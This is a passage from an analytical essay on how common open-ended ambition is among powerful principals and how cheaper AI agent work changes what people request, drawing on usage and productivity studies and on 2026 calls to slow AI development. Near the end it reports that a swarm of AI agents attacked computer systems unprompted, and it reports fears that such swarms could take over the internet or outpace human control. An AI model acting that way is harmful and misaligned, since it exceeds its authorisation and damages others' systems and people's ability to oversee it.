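An r of 5 is an assumption, but it doesn't require an enormous advantage at any one stage of a career. If there are three stages and the ambitious are 1.7 times as likely as others to get through each, they are 4.9 times as likely to get through all three. How long people stay in a post also matters. If contented chief executives retire after eight years and insatiable ones after 20, the ratio of insatiable to contented chief executives in office will be 2.5 times the ratio among those appointed.

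We can estimate r roughly from the term-limit figures. If we treat the third of presidents who tried to stay as having open-ended goals, and take p, the share of the population with such goals, as 20%, the formula gives an r of 2. Outside the strongest democracies, where half tried to stay, r is 4. But the shares for presidents and for the population measure different things, since a person can want unlimited money without wanting to be president for life. The estimates also depend heavily on p. If p is 8%, they rise to about 6 and about 12. If p is 39%, they fall to about 0.8 and 1.6, and an r below 1 would mean that open-ended goals hold people back.

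Other evidence is weaker still, and some of it suggests a low r. In the 33-country survey, social class made no difference to who wanted unlimited money, which is surprising if such people rise faster, though very few respondents can have been anywhere near the top. Elections and promotions may also screen out some insatiable people, or at least those who can't hide how much they want to rise. Some people inherit their positions. If half the positions go to heirs with an r of 1 and half to strivers with an r of 5, people with open-ended goals will hold about 38% of them when p is 20%, compared with 56% if strivers fill every position.

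Work by Wang and colleagues and by Guinote suggests that holding a high position may also make people more ambitious. A count of ambitious people at the top would therefore overstate r, because it would include people whom the position had made ambitious. It would still be the right count for predicting what people at the top ask of AI agents.

For any r above 1, surveys of the public understate how common open-ended goals are among the people who direct large resources. How much they understate it is mostly guesswork, and whether most of these people have open-ended goals depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

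### Counting people or counting what they direct

Even an accurate count of principals could mislead, because they don't all direct the same amount of resources. Suppose two founders each have $1 billion and earn 5% a year after inflation. One spends or gives away her returns, and the other reinvests his. After 23 years, she still has $1 billion and he has about $3.1 billion. If people with open-ended goals typically hold three times as much as others in the same position, they hold 79% of the resources in the example where they fill 56% of the positions, and 57% in the example where they fill 30%.

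Risk can separate the two counts much further. Imagine 200 people with $1 billion each. Half of them value every extra dollar equally, so their η is 0, and the other half have an η of 1. Each can stake everything on a separate venture that has a one-in-ten chance of multiplying their money by 12 and otherwise leaves them with nothing. The average result is $1.2 billion, so the people with an η of 0 accept. The others refuse, because for them no gain could make up for the risk of losing everything. About ten of the gamblers end up with $12 billion each, and about 90 are ruined. People with open-ended wants then make up about 9% of the rich and own about 55% of the money.

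This effect can also work in the opposite direction. A donor with an open-ended cause may give her fortune away quickly and drop off the list of the rich, as Soros partly has. Someone else then directs the money toward the cause, and it no longer appears on a list of billionaires.

Ownership is a poor measure of what a person directs. A chief executive with a quarter of Tesla's votes and the support of other shareholders can direct almost everything the company does. The manager of a large pension fund may own little more than a house but directs money that belongs to millions of savers, who have no say in how it is used. For AI agents, it is more useful to weight principals by how much work they can order than by how much they own.

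Many of the people who direct the most resources are also employees. A chief executive may be content with her own life but work for shareholders who want higher profits every year. If she decides that the company is big enough, they can replace her with someone who disagrees, so the company's demands can remain open-ended even if none of its chief executives has open-ended personal goals.

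## What people ask AI agents to do as the cost falls

Chief executives have always been able to order more work than they could do themselves. Most other people have had no staff, so they could pursue only what they had time to do themselves. A teacher who wanted to write a local history, learn Italian and start a tutoring business would probably have managed one of the three, and an observer couldn't have told whether she stopped because she was satisfied or because she ran out of time. AI agents give her something like a staff, so what she does with them should help to show whether time was what limited her.

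### The limits that agents lift and the ones they leave

An agent can build the tutoring website while the teacher sleeps, and ten agents can do ten jobs at once. Lack of skill also holds her back less. One engineer told Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, about working confidently on kinds of software they had once been afraid to touch.

The teacher still has to decide what she wants and check what she gets. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes how much time this takes at a company that uses agents for nearly everything. By August 2026, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports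 that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, so even an infinitely fast agent would shorten those sessions by only a fifth.

The 80% figure overstates how much attention the agents needed, because an agent also waits while its user is at lunch. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs very little, so a user with more agents than she can supervise may lose nothing by leaving most of them idle.

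People can also give each task less attention. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who produced a blog post by chatting with Claude typically went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer tasks, the typical session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.

Anthropic's employees have also started to delegate the supervision of agents. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of their interactive sessions spent managing other agents' work rose from 10% to 22%. Some have agents that read their messages and compile to-do lists. These agents do only a little of the deciding about what to work on, since most items are presumably requests from colleagues. An agent that came up with new projects would do much more of it.

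### What people request

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, analysed a large sample of messages from 2024 and 2025. By the end of that period, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot. People wanted information or advice in 49% of messages, and wanted ChatGPT to perform a task in 40%. The other 11% mostly expressed a thought or feeling. In messages about work, people asked ChatGPT to perform a task 56% of the time. United Nations University summarises these results in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

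Anthropic's index sorts conversations by what Claude mainly produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Other common outputs included emails, recipes and translations. Neither study counted limited tasks directly, but almost everything on these lists has an obvious end. For example, a request for a recipe, which is most common at six in the evening, can be met within minutes.

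The great majority of requests therefore look limited, but classifying by output would make nearly any request look limited, because it records what Claude produced and not why the person wanted it. The index's "plans or strategies" category often covers travel itineraries and workout schedules at home, and strategies for a business or for online content at work. A travel itinerary is for a holiday that ends, but there may be no size at which a business owner would stop expanding. Anthropic acknowledges that the type of output doesn't reveal its purpose. If a man used thousands of limited tasks to work towards being the richest person in his industry, they would appear in these data as thousands of emails, spreadsheets and summaries.

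Counting requests also treats them as equal in size. Anthropic measures computing effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among conversations about work, those that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. One app took as much computing as 15 explanations or more. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. A count of requests, like a count of principals, can therefore hide where most of the work goes. These figures don't show that richer people ask for more, because they describe tasks and not the incomes of the people asking.

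The clearest examples of open-ended goals come from Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model plan and carry out its own steps towards a goal. The developer Toran Bruce Richards released it in 2023 with a sample agent, Entrepreneur-GPT, whose sole aim was to increase the user's net worth. Other sample goals included growing a Twitter account and running several businesses. None of these goals has an end point. However, developers choose examples to show off their software, so these are evidence of what Richards thought would appeal to people, and only weak evidence of what users went on to request. Auto-GPT was also too unreliable to run a business, so nobody learned how long users would have let it continue.

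In 2026, agents are reliable enough for people to leave them running. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that even non-technical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that watch their email and calendars and brief them before meetings. A standing instruction like this has no end date, but its aim is limited, because once the agent has dealt with the inbox it has nothing to do until the next message. By contrast, an agent told to grow a Twitter account can always do more. A user could therefore keep a hundred agents running permanently without giving any of them an open-ended goal. Neither of the two usage studies separates limited instructions from open-ended ones, though this difference matters more than whether an agent ever switches off.

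### Whether cheaper work leads people to stop earlier

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, just over double. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

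AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Stricter methods gave a smaller average effect, but He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

The developers didn't use the time they saved to work less. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If active days measure effort, each pull request took about half as much effort as before, and total effort rose by 8%. The stopping rule gives this result when η is about 0.9, just below the value of 1 at which total effort stays the same however little effort each task takes. But these figures don't measure what the developers wanted, because they would be the same if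 the developers had been ordered to double their output and would have preferred to work less.

Developers at one company gave AI agents much more work, and the growth in their output badly understated the increase. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times. The company paid for all usage and set no limits. Some of the increase came from developers who switched from another tool, but Claude Code spending per pull request still rose more than tenfold.

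The developers also coped with limited attention by reading only some of the work, as the lawyer could with her case summaries. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total more than tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

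Agents can increase the amount of work done by much more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added interactive agents, and by 180% once they added autonomous ones. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

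Demirer and colleagues put the difference down to steps that still need people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard production formula with that elasticity, output is

(a × A^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of coding, H is the human work on everything else, and a is the weight on coding, with A and H both starting at 1. If a is 0.57, the observed 180% rise in coding produces the observed 30% rise in releases. But if H stays the same, more coding can't raise releases more than about 33% above their starting level. After the 180% rise, a developer could therefore ask agents for ten times as much code and have almost nothing extra to release, until agents took over some of the other steps too.

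Output at Anthropic rose unevenly as well. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose about 5.1 times, contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, deals per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. An engineer can add code without asking anyone outside the company, while a salesperson needs a customer and a recruiter needs a candidate. Anthropic was also growing fast and sells AI agents, so these numbers probably show the agents' effect at its most favourable.

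Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total usage hadn't risen. People have limited time for apps, so a new one mostly takes users from others, much as the architects' extra studies competed for one commission. Some of the new apps may still have been better than the ones they replaced.

The developers at He's company were following an order, but people sometimes do more without one. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months of 2025 studying a technology company with about 200 employees that offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Their article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread work over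 more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers started writing code. Some people sent a last prompt just before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

Willison (2026), a software developer, recognised the effect in his own work and called his productivity boost exhausting. The employees' workload grew without their noticing, and Ranganathan and Ye warn that such growth can lead to burnout and worse decisions once the novelty is gone. Agents had spared the employees some tiring work but given them many half-finished jobs to keep track of, so fatigue may yet limit how much they take on. The study covers one company, has no comparison group, and relies on observation and interviews rather than counting hours. It is good evidence that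 making work easier can lead people to do more, but it can't show how common that is.

### Ambition and employers' orders

In most of these studies, employees direct the agents but their employer sets the goals, so the employer is the principal. An employee who finishes her week's work by Wednesday will usually get more work rather than two days off. Her use of an agent is therefore better evidence of how much the company wants than of how much she wants.

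The company's order to double output may have mattered more than the results of He and colleagues first suggest. Output rose by only about 10% after the announcement, and most of the increase came later, as each developer used AI more. But the announcement set off the wave in which most of them adopted Claude Code, and everyone faced the same target. The data end in April 2026, just as the company was reaching that target, so we can't tell whether the developers would then have eased off or their managers would have asked them to double their output again.

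Pressure can come from colleagues too. Ranganathan and Ye found that as people saw what others could do with AI, they came to expect faster work and relied on AI more as a result. Each employee may have freely chosen to do extra work, but together they may have set a standard that none of them wanted. An Anthropic employee quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

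Academics have more freedom to choose their own projects. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that the 20% who used coding agents posted more working papers than those who didn't. But researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use these tools, and they might have written more papers without them. Academics also compete for jobs and promotions that depend on publications, so it is hard to tell whether they write more because they want to know more or because they need to keep up.

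People are more likely to choose for themselves what they do at weekends. Anthropic's index shows personal use rising from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about starting a business are most common on Saturdays and Sundays. In Claude Code, the activities that grow most at weekends include designing AI agents, automated trading and gaming. So some people use their free time to pursue further ambitions, as the teacher would have done with her tutoring business. But these figures are shares of the conversations that took place. Someone who finished her work early on Friday and went walking until Monday would not appear in the weekend data, so usage records make people look harder to satisfy than they are.

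Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular Claude users to "dream big" and describe the economy they hoped AI would bring in ten years. Just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time. Over half also hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, so at least some of those who wanted less drudgery didn't want to do less overall. The sample was far from typical, with many programmers and managers and only 12% women. Still, the answers suggest that many people who now do more with AI would accept a shorter week if their employers and competitors allowed it.

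### The calls to slow AI development

In September 2026, some of the people who direct the most AI research asked for it to slow down, which might look like ambition levelling off at the very top. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

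Amodei's stated reasons were about safety. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and he feared that they could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. A swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems without being told to, and he worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. None of this suggests that he wanted less from AI. In the same essay, he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and promises that progress will still seem fast.

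Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the first step is for Anthropic to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, whatever other companies do. Altman promised to match this. In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on progress. The third step would be wider agreements that include authoritarian governments. Evaluators may find reasons to delay a model, but their presence alone doesn't slow a company down. The steps that would directly limit speed depend on rivals taking part.

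Someone who has enough can stop regardless of what other people do. The two architects would each have gained from a limit on design studies, but only if it applied to both. Supporting restraint only if rivals are also restrained therefore fits a contest better than it fits satisfied ambition. In the contest model, a competitor with a large lead would refuse such a limit. So if the leading companies sincerely support a shared limit, either none of them thinks it is safely ahead, or they care about something besides winning.

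But a company that is sincerely concerned about safety also has reason to slow down only if its rivals do. If it slows down alone, a careless company may build the dangerous system first, and the careful one will have given up its lead without making anyone safer. Amodei writes that simply not building the technology would leave it to authoritarian powers. A chief executive might ask everyone to slow down together out of fear of a rival's accident or of a rival's victory, and we can't tell which from the request.

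The timing is better evidence that safety mattered. AI companies had been competing for years, so a wish to escape the contest can't by itself explain why the calls came in September 2026, soon after the attack by the swarm and while AI development was speeding up. Executives may also have hoped to influence regulation or to keep worried staff. Singh reports that two researchers had recently left Anthropic, both of whom criticised the race to build more capable systems. They gave up their part in it without waiting for rivals to agree, but they too gave safety as their reason, and a company can hire replacements.

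Musk's support for slowing down was also narrower than his post suggested. According to Outlook India, he later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. If they did that, the companies would still ask as much of their own AI agents as before, and only their customers would have to wait for the new capabilities.
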